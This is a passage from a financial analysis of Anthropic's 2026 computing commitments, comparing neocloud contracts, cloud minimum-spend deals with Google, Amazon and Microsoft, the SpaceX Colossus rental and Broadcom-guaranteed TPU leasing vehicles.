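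Anthropic gets the capacity through a chain of companies. Bitdeer Technologies, a Bitcoin mining company, bought a campus at Tydal in central Norway in 2024 to run mining machines on hydropower. It has since leased out the campus under a colocation lease, in which the landlord provides the building, power and cooling and the tenant brings the computers. The 16-year lease is worth $4.7 billion, according to Bitdeer's law firm, Lowenstein Sandler. A single eight-year extension would take the total to $8 billion.

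Volta has to pay for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the same generation of chips that Nscale plans to use, install them at Tydal and rent them to Anthropic. Former managers from the asset management industry founded Volta in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* (2026). Their background suits Volta's main job, which is raising money for equipment that other firms make and house. Forkast reports that the company is based in Singapore. The Paypers reported that Nvidia backs Volta, so Volta, like Nscale, buys its chips from one of its backers.

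Sources give different figures for the size of the site. Volta gave its capacity as 133 MW, while the lease covers 121 MW of critical IT load. Particle News gives 180 MW of installed capacity, which presumably includes all the electrical equipment on the campus.

The two contracts allow a rough estimate of how Volta's business would work:

- $10 billion ÷ 6 years ≈ $1.67 billion a year from Anthropic to Volta
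- $4.7 billion ÷ 16 years ≈ $294 million a year from Volta to Bitdeer

Volta would keep about $1.37 billion a year, or $8.2 billion over six years, to cover chips, interest, staff and profit. It might also have to pay for electricity, because landlords often charge colocation tenants for power on top of the rent. Anthropic would pay about $12.5 million a year per megawatt on Volta's figure of 133 MW, or $13.8 million on the smaller IT figure. Both are below the roughly $16 million it agreed with Nscale. One plausible reason is that Tydal already has a power supply, whereas Nscale has to build a power station. The estimate assumes that Tydal supplies everything in the contract. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease* reports that only part of the service comes from there. If so, Volta would have to pay for other sites too.

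A bigger concern for Volta is that its lease lasts ten years longer than Anthropic's contract. When Anthropic's six years end, Volta will still owe Bitdeer about $2.9 billion in rent, and its chips will be six years old. It would then have to persuade Anthropic to renew, or find another customer and probably buy new machines. Anthropic faces the same mismatch at the sites it leases itself, but Volta carries the risk here.

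A failure by any of the three companies would affect the other two. If Bitdeer finished the building late, Volta might be paying interest on chips it could not switch on, and Anthropic would go without the capacity. If Volta could not raise the money, Bitdeer would receive no rent for the hall it had converted. Anthropic could then try to deal directly with Bitdeer, but it would need chips, and no one has disclosed whether it has a right to take over the lease. If Anthropic stopped paying, Volta would lose its main income while still owing rent to Bitdeer. The companies have not disclosed any guarantee from a stronger company, like the one Broadcom gave the lenders on Anthropic's leased TPUs.

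In March, months before the Anthropic deal, Bitdeer hired a Norwegian contractor, Data Center Installations, to convert the Tydal site for Vera Rubin systems, according to Atlas21's *Bitdeer* (2026). The contractor was to finish in December 2026, and Volta planned to hand over the capacity in two phases ending in March 2027, which would be well ahead of Nscale. The conversion is still a substantial project, as Ticong (2026) stressed in *Anthropic’s Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway*. Mining machines can stop for an hour without much harm and exchange little data with each other, whereas Vera Rubin racks need liquid cooling and very fast networks, and use far more power per square metre.

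### Lambda

News of the Lambda contract broke on 31 August, five days after the news about Nscale. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had signed a $35 billion cloud agreement with Lambda, an Nvidia-backed neocloud, according to Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda*. None of the companies commented publicly at first. w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* reports that Lambda was also preparing to list its shares at a target valuation of about $12 billion, just over a third of the contract's value.

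The capacity is to come from a data centre that Hut 8, another former Bitcoin miner, is building in Nueces County, on the Gulf coast of Texas. Nvidia supplies the chips and holds the lease on the building, which is less common. Lambda will run the machines and sell Anthropic access to them as a cloud service. The contract's length, capacity in megawatts and start date are undisclosed. At the price per megawatt that Anthropic agreed with Nscale, $35 billion would pay for about 360 MW over six years, but Lambda's price may differ.

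Anthropic confirmed the commitment in its prospectus, and the amendment of 2 November gave its main condition. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that $34.9 billion of the commitment ends if Lambda does not secure its lease on the facility. That is almost exactly the value the Journal had reported, so nearly all of the reported deal depends on the lease.

The condition makes sense because Lambda does not control the building. Nvidia presumably took the lease because Hut 8 and its lenders want a tenant who can certainly pay the rent for many years, and Nvidia is much safer than Lambda. Google's guarantee serves a similar purpose at the Fluidstack sites. Lambda still needs either a sublease from Nvidia or Nvidia's agreement to transfer the main lease. Until it has one, it has nowhere to install the machines, and neither Anthropic nor Lambda would want to remain bound to a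 $34.9 billion service contract that Lambda could not fulfill.

Nvidia therefore has a lot of influence over whether Anthropic gets this capacity. It has good reasons to let Lambda have the building, because it backs Lambda and wants to sell the chips. But it could also offer the building to another customer if Lambda struggled to raise money or somebody else would pay more. Anthropic would then owe none of the $34.9 billion, but it would have to look for hundreds of megawatts elsewhere. Like the Nscale contract, this commitment is conditional, and Anthropic can't count on the capacity until Lambda has the lease.

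### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the most established of the neoclouds that supply Anthropic, and it was the first to announce its agreement, on 10 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* (2026), the multi-year agreement gives Anthropic phased access to Nvidia GPUs in American data centres, with an option to expand. Anthropic planned to use the GPUs mainly to serve Claude to customers. CoreWeave did not disclose the price, the exact length, the number of megawatts or the generation of Nvidia chips.

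Unlike Volta and Nscale, CoreWeave already had a large business when it made the deal. It had 32 data centres with more than 250,000 GPUs, and its revenue in 2025 was $5.13 billion. In March it raised another $8.5 billion by borrowing against its GPUs. Its main weakness was its dependence on Microsoft, which provided about 67% of its 2025 revenue. Anthropic was therefore useful as a different kind of customer, although Meta's $21 billion expansion, announced a day earlier, probably did more to reduce that dependence.

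Many accounts value the Anthropic agreement at $6.8 billion, but the evidence for that figure is thin. In July, Cape Fear Advisors traced it to CoreWeave's press release and a Forbes article. The release gave no financial terms, so the figure appears to rest on Forbes alone. A search of everything CoreWeave had filed with the SEC in 2026 found no mention of Anthropic. By November, Anthropic's prospectus was public, but Cape Fear Advisors still found the relationship only in CoreWeave's press releases and an investor presentation, which carry less legal weight than a prospectus or formal SEC filings.

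The $6.8 billion figure is still plausible. It would be about a tenth of the more than $66 billion of contracted work CoreWeave had in April. Spread over five years, a common length for such contracts, it would come to $1.36 billion a year, compared with the more than $12 billion of revenue CoreWeave expected in 2026. A company could reasonably leave a customer of that size unnamed. The agreement itself is well established, because CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, spoke about it publicly, but its value is better treated as a rough estimate.

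### The four contracts compared

| | Akamai | Volta | Lambda | CoreWeave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First public | 7 May 2026; much larger contract on 24 September | 4 August 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| Length | Seven years | Six years, as reported | Undisclosed | "Multi-year" |
| Value | About $11.6 billion, probably on top of $1.8 billion from May | $10 billion | About $35 billion | $6.8 billion, poorly supported |
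| Place | Akamai's distributed network | Tydal, Norway | Nueces County, Texas | United States |
| Capacity | Undisclosed | 133 MW, or 121 MW of IT load | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Chips | CPUs | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Nvidia, type undisclosed | Nvidia, type undisclosed |
| Start | Late 2027 for the September contract | Two phases, to March 2027 | Undisclosed | In phases |
| Way out | Serious outage or unfixed breach | Undisclosed | $34.9 billion ends if Lambda fails to secure its lease | Undisclosed |
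| Who named Anthropic | Akamai | Unnamed sources | Unnamed sources, then Anthropic | CoreWeave |

The most important thing these contracts share is that the supplier, or a backer, has to pay for the machines before Anthropic pays for the service. Akamai can fund some of this from its established business, but Volta and Lambda depend more on outside finance, which became harder for neoclouds to get during the autumn. Elon Musk wrote on 25 October that lenders had nearly stopped funding companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among neoclouds. Musk had an interest in saying this because his company SpaceX competes with them for Anthropic's business, but the falls in neocloud share prices that month suggest that many investors had similar worries.

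Nvidia makes the chips for three of the four contracts, those with Volta, Lambda and CoreWeave. It also backs all three companies and holds the lease on Lambda's building. A shortage of Nvidia's newest systems, or a decision by Nvidia to back fewer young companies, could delay more than one of these projects at once. Akamai is less exposed because its contract is for CPUs, though it has had to compete for memory.

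The public terms mostly protect Anthropic from paying for capacity that never arrives. They give it much less assurance that the capacity will arrive or that the price will stay the same. In the November amendment, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic warned that if its suppliers' financing failed or became more expensive, capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A supplier whose loans had become too expensive could ask Anthropic for more money, and Anthropic might well pay if it needed the machines soon.

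## Cloud contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which depend far less on nervous lenders than Nscale and Lambda do. According to the amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $276.2 billion with the three companies, about 31% of all its commitments at the time by Sean's count. It had also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, but either company can end that agreement in 2027.

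### Three minimum-spend contracts

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum spend | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Term | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Average per year | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Main chips | Google's TPUs | Amazon's Trainium | Nvidia GPUs |
| Capacity announced | Over 1 GW in 2025, then about 3.5 GW with Broadcom | Up to 5 GW | Up to 1 GW |
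| First figure made public | "Tens of billions" | About $100 billion | $30 billion |

Press reports in October 2025 described a deal with Google for up to a million TPUs and more than 1 GW, worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced another TPU agreement, with Google and Broadcom, without giving a price, according to the timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Broadcom disclosed that month that the agreement covers about 3.5 GW, starting in 2027. Anthropic will receive some of this capacity as leased chips, so the gigawatts don't correspond directly to the Google Cloud minimum.

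That minimum rose quickly during the autumn. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported $111 billion from a draft prospectus that surfaced on 20 October. The public filing six days later listed $114.5 billion, and the amendment a week after that listed $121.3 billion. Anthropic and Google signed the contract in March and kept amending it through October, so the increases presumably reflect new orders.

An earlier press report valued the Google commitment at $200 billion over five years. Zinner, who had cited that report, declined to treat the prospectus figure as a correction because the two figures may cover different agreements. The $200 billion may have included part of a separate TPU purchase for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic expects to pay Google and other providers $125 billion to $150 billion for that capacity, but leaves the purchase out of its table of commitments because the total depends on how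 much the providers deliver and at what price.

The reported value of Amazon's contract has barely changed, from about $100 billion in early reports to $110 billion in the draft and both public versions of the prospectus. That amount is hard to reconcile with the announced capacity of 5,000 MW. Over ten years, it comes to $2.2 million per MW a year, about a seventh of what Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale. Amazon's Trainium chips are probably cheaper than Nvidia's, since Amazon designs them and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, but they are very unlikely to be that much cheaper.

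Anthropic might take up to 5 GW and must spend at least $110 billion. At half of Nscale's price, $11 billion a year would pay for about 1.4 GW. Anthropic would have to spend several times the minimum to use all 5 GW.

The Microsoft contract grew by the largest percentage. In November 2025, Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the companies announced that Anthropic might also take up to 1 GW of Nvidia systems. The commitment was $31 billion in the draft prospectus and $44.9 billion in the October filing, about 50% more than originally announced. The spending period began only in November 2026, a year after the companies signed.

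Anthropic amended its prospectus twice more before the listing, on 10 November and 17 November, the second time with *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors found the Google and Amazon minimums unchanged in the 10 November amendment.

The contracts are large for Anthropic but fairly small relative to the suppliers' revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that their yearly value equals 4.1% of revenue for Alphabet (Google's parent company), 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. The contracts matter more to the suppliers' growth. Anthropic's $110 billion contract with Amazon makes up about 19% of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business, which is the work customers have ordered but Amazon has not yet provided.

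### If the capacity arrives late

Anthropic owes the minimums even if it leaves machines idle, but it is less clear what it owes when the supplier is late and no machines are available.

The Microsoft contract is the clearest on this point, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, according to Sean. If the delay affects Anthropic's blocks, Anthropic could cancel them, but it would probably wait because it has been short of machines all year.

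According to Zinner's summary, Anthropic's duty to make up a spending shortfall with Google and Amazon has "certain adjustments and exceptions". These very likely cover late delivery, either by lowering the minimum or by giving Anthropic more time to reach it, because a careful buyer would not sign a contract without that protection. For example, if Anthropic had to spend $11 billion with Amazon in one year, but Amazon opened half the buildings late and had only $6 billion of capacity to sell, Anthropic would otherwise owe $5 billion for capacity Amazon could not supply.

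Outsiders, including investors, have only Anthropic's own summary of the terms and can't check it against the contracts. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its October prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews them, and the material contracts it lists include none of the three cloud service agreements. The exhibits do include financing agreements with Google and Amazon, but many of the commercial terms are blacked out.

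### SpaceX

Anthropic rented from SpaceX because SpaceX had machines already running. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic did not give a price.

SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in the prospectus it had to publish for its own share sale. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, for a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By 12 June, when SpaceX issued its final prospectus, the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and a second site, Colossus II.

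The companies then enlarged the deal several times. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared SpaceX's description in June with Anthropic's in October:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Most that Anthropic would pay | About $44 billion to $46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Full term | To May 2029 | Into 2029 |
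| Earliest date for notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end after notice | About early November 2026 | Early April 2027 and the end of May 2027 |

Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026. From then on, it would pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the average yearly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. At June's price per GPU, that would pay for about 800,000 GPUs.

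Anthropic has firmly committed to only a small part of the $120.5 billion. Even if both agreements ran to the end of May 2027, six months at the full rate would cost $18.6 billion, less than a sixth of that amount.

### Why Anthropic accepted a higher price

The June terms allow a rough comparison with Nscale:

- $1.25 billion × 12 ÷ 325,000 GPUs ≈ $46,000 per GPU a year
- 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1's average power use ≈ 440 MW
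- $15 billion ÷ 440 MW ≈ $34 million per MW a year

SpaceX's price per megawatt is about twice what Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale. Its price per GPU is about the same as the earlier estimate for Nscale, but SpaceX's GPUs are older and do less work than the Vera Rubin systems that Nscale plans to install. The megawatt figure is rough, and the true price per megawatt would be lower if the GPUs at Colossus II use more power than those at Colossus 1.

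Anthropic agreed to pay so much mainly because cheaper capacity did not exist yet. Demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, and Cowork, its tool for office work, surprised the company in 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Capacity ordered from Nscale in the spring would not have been ready for customers by the summer.

Serving those customers was profitable enough to justify the price. In the first half of 2026, producing tokens for customers cost Anthropic only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At double the price, it would have cost about 30 cents, which is still far better than turning customers away and perhaps losing them to a competitor for good. The price is harder to justify for research capacity, which brings in no revenue until a new model is ready, and possibly not even then.

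The shorter commitment can also save money. Six years at Nscale's price comes to about $97 million per megawatt, and Anthropic would owe nearly all of it even if it needed the machines for only one year. A contract that costs twice as much per year but that Anthropic can end early is cheaper in total if it needs the capacity for less than about three years. Anthropic seems to expect to need it for less time than that, since it told investors that it plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would end the SpaceX agreements first, which seems right given their cost.

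Anthropic may not have paid extra for the right to end its agreements with SpaceX. Musk wrote on 28 May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX could use the machines itself, since it trains Grok, a competitor to Claude, at Colossus II. It also had a legal reason to stress how easily the agreements could end. On 29 May, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. SpaceX replied that it did not have to because its business did not depend substantially on them. It argued that either side could end the agreements and that it could easily find other customers for the capacity.

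If both sides wanted to be able to end the contract, most of the premium probably reflects scarcity. The later terms fit this reading. By October the companies had moved the first date for notice from August to January, which suggests both had come to value some certainty.

The exit is also a risk for Anthropic. If SpaceX gave notice in January 2027, Anthropic would lose the capacity under that agreement in early April, at least half a year before Nscale's first machines are due. At full delivery, the two agreements would cost about as much each month as all of Anthropic's computing did in the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic would struggle to replace them quickly.

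SpaceX would also lose a lot, since Cape Fear Advisors put the yearly value of the Anthropic agreements at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX's claim that it could easily find other customers was more believable in June, when the monthly fee was well under half what it is now. SpaceX would probably give notice only if it badly needed the machines for Grok or had a buyer willing to pay more. It might also use the threat of notice to raise the price.

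### The short-term bill in the third quarter

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's report on the November amendment. That was about half of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure that quarter. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to the short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

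Anthropic did not disclose how much it would have paid for the same capacity on long contracts. If it had paid half as much, it would have saved $2.5 billion and made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion. But no supplier was offering it that capacity on a long contract for the summer of 2026, and without the capacity it would also have had less revenue.

Anthropic did not name the supplier or suppliers of this short-term capacity. SpaceX reported that 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion, came from a customer it called "Customer B". On 29 October Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic.

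The two sums may well be the same money. Customer B's payments averaged about $1.68 billion a month, between the June fee of $1.25 billion and the later $3.1 billion, as one would expect while SpaceX was adding capacity. But the filings establish only that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing and that SpaceX has one very large customer. The connection between them comes solely from Bloomberg's report, and Cape Fear Advisors was careful not to go beyond it. Anthropic could have rented short-term capacity from several companies, and it might classify part of the SpaceX deal differently, since the agreements can run until 2029.

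If SpaceX delivered everything on schedule in December, it would bill Anthropic about $9.3 billion for the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic's spending on expensive, cancellable capacity will therefore probably rise before it falls.

### Investors, customers and rivals

SpaceX is both a supplier to Anthropic and a competitor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have more roles than SpaceX does. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) describes their roles and Nvidia's.

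| | Investment | Supplies Anthropic with | Sells Claude to its own customers | Competes with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $18 billion by June 2026 | Cloud services and Trainium | Yes | Yes |
| Google | $10 billion in March 2026, after earlier investments | Cloud services and TPUs | Yes | Yes, with Gemini |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | Cloud services | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | GPUs, through cloud companies | No | Not directly |

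Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, buying $8 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and $10 billion in shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for the computing capacity in their commercial agreements.

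Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more until December 2030. The money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and partly on conditions in its computing agreements with other companies. Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic listed, and any purchase would reduce the remaining financing by the same amount.

These investors hold mostly non-voting shares, according to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. The agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own cap. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that were due to become shares but would have taken it above 12%. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

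The three cloud companies also sell Claude through their marketplaces, where businesses can add it to their existing cloud bills. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and Anthropic pays the cloud companies a fee on them. Anthropic depends on the cloud companies more through these sales than through their shareholdings. A cloud company could promote its own model above Claude, or raise its fee, without breaking the contract for computing capacity.

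Anthropic's suppliers also know a lot about its plans because they can see how much capacity it orders and when. Forlini reported that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business that could shape their own strategies. Anthropic didn't claim that any supplier had done this, and a prospectus normally lists whatever might go wrong.

Nvidia has no large cloud contract with Anthropic, but it sells GPUs to the companies that rent them to Anthropic. Rijo estimated that Nvidia's GPUs underlie up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals. Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments in Anthropic on the same day as its $30 billion Azure commitment, which suggests that the purchase and the funding were negotiated together.

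### The criticism of circular money

Critics of the AI industry object that deals like these pass the same money back and forth between companies. For example, if Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's servers, Amazon reports $5 billion of cloud revenue and Anthropic appears to be growing, even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Investors then value Anthropic more highly, which lets Amazon also report a profit on its Anthropic shares.

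Parts of this description fit Anthropic. Amazon's remaining $15 billion investment becomes available as computing capacity arrives, so Amazon supplies money at about the time Anthropic needs it to pay Amazon. Amazon also recorded a paper gain of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly on its Anthropic shares. By the end of September it valued its whole Anthropic position at $238.7 billion.

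Similarly, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its main investors, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

But investors' money could cover only a minority of what Anthropic owes the cloud companies:

- Amazon: $18 billion invested and $15 billion available, or 30% of the $110.0 billion minimum
- Google: $10 billion invested in March and $20 billion available, or 25% of the $121.3 billion minimum
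- Microsoft: up to $5 billion, or 11% of the $44.9 billion minimum

Together that is $68 billion, about a quarter of the $276.2 billion. Including Google's earlier investments would raise the share a little. The share would be lower if Anthropic did not spend every dollar with the company that invested it, and the total includes $8 billion that Amazon provided before the present contract existed. Anthropic has to find at least about $200 billion elsewhere.

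So far Anthropic has got most of the money it needed from customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had merely been passing its investors' money back to them, it would have spent much more of it. By Kahn's figures, about 80% of its revenue came from businesses paying for what they used.

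Some of those businesses are the cloud companies themselves, which use Claude in their own products, and that part of the revenue is circular. Most marketplace sales are not circular, because the cloud company collects the payment but another business is buying Claude. PitchBook (2026) called Amazon and Google Anthropic's "largest revenue counterparties", which is true of the billing but overstates their role as final customers.

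The reply is convincing about the past but weaker about the next few years, because Anthropic's payments will rise steeply and it may need the investors' money it has not yet spent. PitchBook's main worry was that Amazon or Google might pull back, which would hurt both Anthropic's sales and its access to capital. Google's financing has a similar weakness because Google can postpone the part tied to revenue if Anthropic misses its targets, which is when Anthropic would be most likely to need the money. Anthropic would still have to make its minimum payments to Google.

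Amazon would have a strong reason to be patient in such a crisis. Its Anthropic holdings were worth more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's services, so forcing Anthropic into default over an unpaid cloud bill could cost Amazon far more than the bill. Amazon could instead give Anthropic longer to pay, or waive its ownership cap and accept more shares, though the published terms don't oblige it to do either.

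## Leased chips and dedicated data centres

When Anthropic rents from a cloud company or a neocloud, it pays for the supplier's profit as well as the machines, and its largest suppliers also compete with Claude. Anthropic Direct is meant to reduce both problems. Under this arrangement, Anthropic leases chips and buildings through separate contracts and pays partners to run them. Forlini reported that Anthropic told investors Direct would take a growing share of its computing investment and bring "long-term economic advantages". The first Direct data centre opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

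### How a project comes together

A typical project goes through these steps, roughly in this order:

1. A developer finds land, secures a power supply and obtains permits.
2. Anthropic, or an operator such as Fluidstack acting for it, signs a long lease on a building that does not exist yet.
3. The developer's project company borrows against the promised rent and builds the data centre.
4. Anthropic signs a separate lease for chips, which lasts five years in the Broadcom deals.
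5. A special-purpose vehicle borrows money, buys the chips and has them delivered as the halls become ready.
6. Anthropic pays rent on the building and the chips, and most of that money goes to the two sets of lenders.
7. If the rent stops, a larger company such as Google or Broadcom covers part of the lenders' losses.

Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, says its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". This makes sense because the building is a small part of the cost. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that a building with power rents for about $2 million per MW a year, while a full cloud service on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems costs about $16 million, which matches the earlier estimate for Nscale. Anthropic can therefore reserve space for future chips at about an eighth of the cost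 of a cloud service and choose the chips later. It still risks chips being scarce when the building is ready.

### The first Broadcom vehicle

Google's TPU is by far the largest case. Google owns the chip's architecture and software. Broadcom turns the architecture into a manufacturable layout and supplies parts such as the high-speed links, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. Anthropic can also use TPUs through its $121.3 billion Google Cloud contract, but Google owns and runs those machines.

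Bloomberg reported on 6 June 2026 that two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, had completed a financing of about $35 billion to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Epoch AI gives the debt as $34.5 billion, for more than 1 GW of systems. The vehicle raised its money in four parts:

| Part | Amount | Annual interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, senior debt | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
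| A2, senior debt | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | No |

Banks bought the A1 debt. The buyers of A2 included Athene, Apollo's insurance business, which needs safe long-term income to pay its policyholders. According to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, Atlas SP Partners, another Apollo business, supplied the equity and so became the vehicle's owner in practice. The equity is only about 2% of the money, so it can absorb very small losses before the junior lenders start to lose money.

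The vehicle draws the money in about 16 stages, and Epoch AI expected it to have drawn around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Once it has drawn the full amount, it would pay about $2.1 billion a year in interest, an average rate of 6%, if Treasuries yield 4%.

Suppose Anthropic defaults after two years, when the vehicle still owes its senior lenders $20 billion, and the used racks sell for $8 billion. The senior lenders would get all $8 billion, Broadcom would pay them the other $12 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom's guarantee is capped at $29 billion, less than the $30 billion of senior debt.

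The guarantee is riskier for Broadcom than the example suggests. Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI computing has fallen, and in that case used TPUs would also sell for much less. Few companies could take a gigawatt of them anyway, though Google is an obvious candidate.

In return, Broadcom sells a lot of equipment. Analysts at Mizuho, a Japanese bank, estimated that Anthropic would bring Broadcom $21 billion of AI revenue in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. The 2027 estimate is more than a third of the $115 billion that Broadcom expects from AI chips in its 2027 financial year.

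The guarantee's value to Anthropic is harder to work out. The A2 lenders accepted an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders did, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats that gap as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because A2 also has first claim on the money. But it is an upper limit only if lenders would have supplied another $24 billion at 8.5% without the guarantee. They might have wanted a higher rate for such a large sum, or refused to lend it.

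### What leasing saves

The terms of the first vehicle give a rough cost for Anthropic Direct. Assume 1,000 MW of TPUs, with rent that repays all the debt over five years at 6%:

- Chips: $8.2 billion a year, or $8.2 million per MW
- Building with power: about $2 million per MW
- Electricity: about $0.7 million per MW
- Total: about $11 million per MW a year

That is about a third less than the $16 million Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale. Staff, repairs and the operator's fee would narrow the gap, and the saving per token could be larger or smaller because a megawatt of TPUs does a different amount of work from a megawatt of Nvidia's chips. The gap is still wide enough to explain why Anthropic wants to lease more of its capacity this way. 22V Research expects Broadcom chips to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade, with Nvidia's share peaking in 2027.

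In return for the lower price, Anthropic takes on work and risk that a cloud company would normally handle. It has to make sure the chips and the building are ready at about the same time. Anthropic may owe rent on chips that arrive before there is anywhere to plug them in, and it pays for an empty building if the chips arrive late.

### The $63 billion vehicle

On 26 October, the day Anthropic's prospectus became public, Broadcom and four financial companies announced a second, larger vehicle. It will borrow $63 billion to buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the three banks are arranging the senior debt, and Blackstone is the only committed provider of the junior debt. Broadcom guarantees an amount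 equal to the senior debt.

The companies did not publish the split. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, cites two unnamed sources who put the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. If they are right, about $19.5 billion, or 31% of the debt, has no guarantee from Broadcom, compared with 13% in the first vehicle. Lenders were apparently willing to rely much more on Anthropic's own ability to pay in October than in June.

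The banks plan to sell about half of the senior debt to investors in investment-grade bonds, according to 金融界's *博通与美银黑石等达成630亿美元交易，为Anthropic采购芯片提供融资* (2026). Anthropic does not have to wait for those sales, because the banks have already committed the money. If bond investors wanted a higher return, the banks would probably lose money on the sale or keep more of the debt, and they would be less keen to arrange a third vehicle.

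Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the deal "validates that there is capital available" for AI computing. But Broadcom guarantees most of the debt, so the deal doesn't show that capital would be available without its backing. The two guarantees could total about $72.5 billion, although Broadcom's exposure would probably peak below that because Anthropic will be repaying the first vehicle while the second is still buying chips. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would grow if it supported several such deals in a short time.

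In its regulatory filings, Broadcom named Anthropic in April as the buyer of 3.5 GW of TPU capacity, but its June note on the financing referred only to "a customer". Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* identified the customer as Anthropic by matching the five-year leases and Broadcom-designed racks in the note with the public announcements. The match is convincing, and Anthropic's prospectus has since confirmed the relationship.

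### What $125.2 billion and $161.2 billion measure

Two totals circulate for Anthropic's TPU leases. The smaller one, $125.2 billion, is five years of rent excluding interest, according to Forlini. Rent without interest should be close to the price of the equipment, since the rent repays the money that bought it. The capacity figures support this:

- $125.2 billion ÷ 3.5 GW ≈ $36 billion per GW
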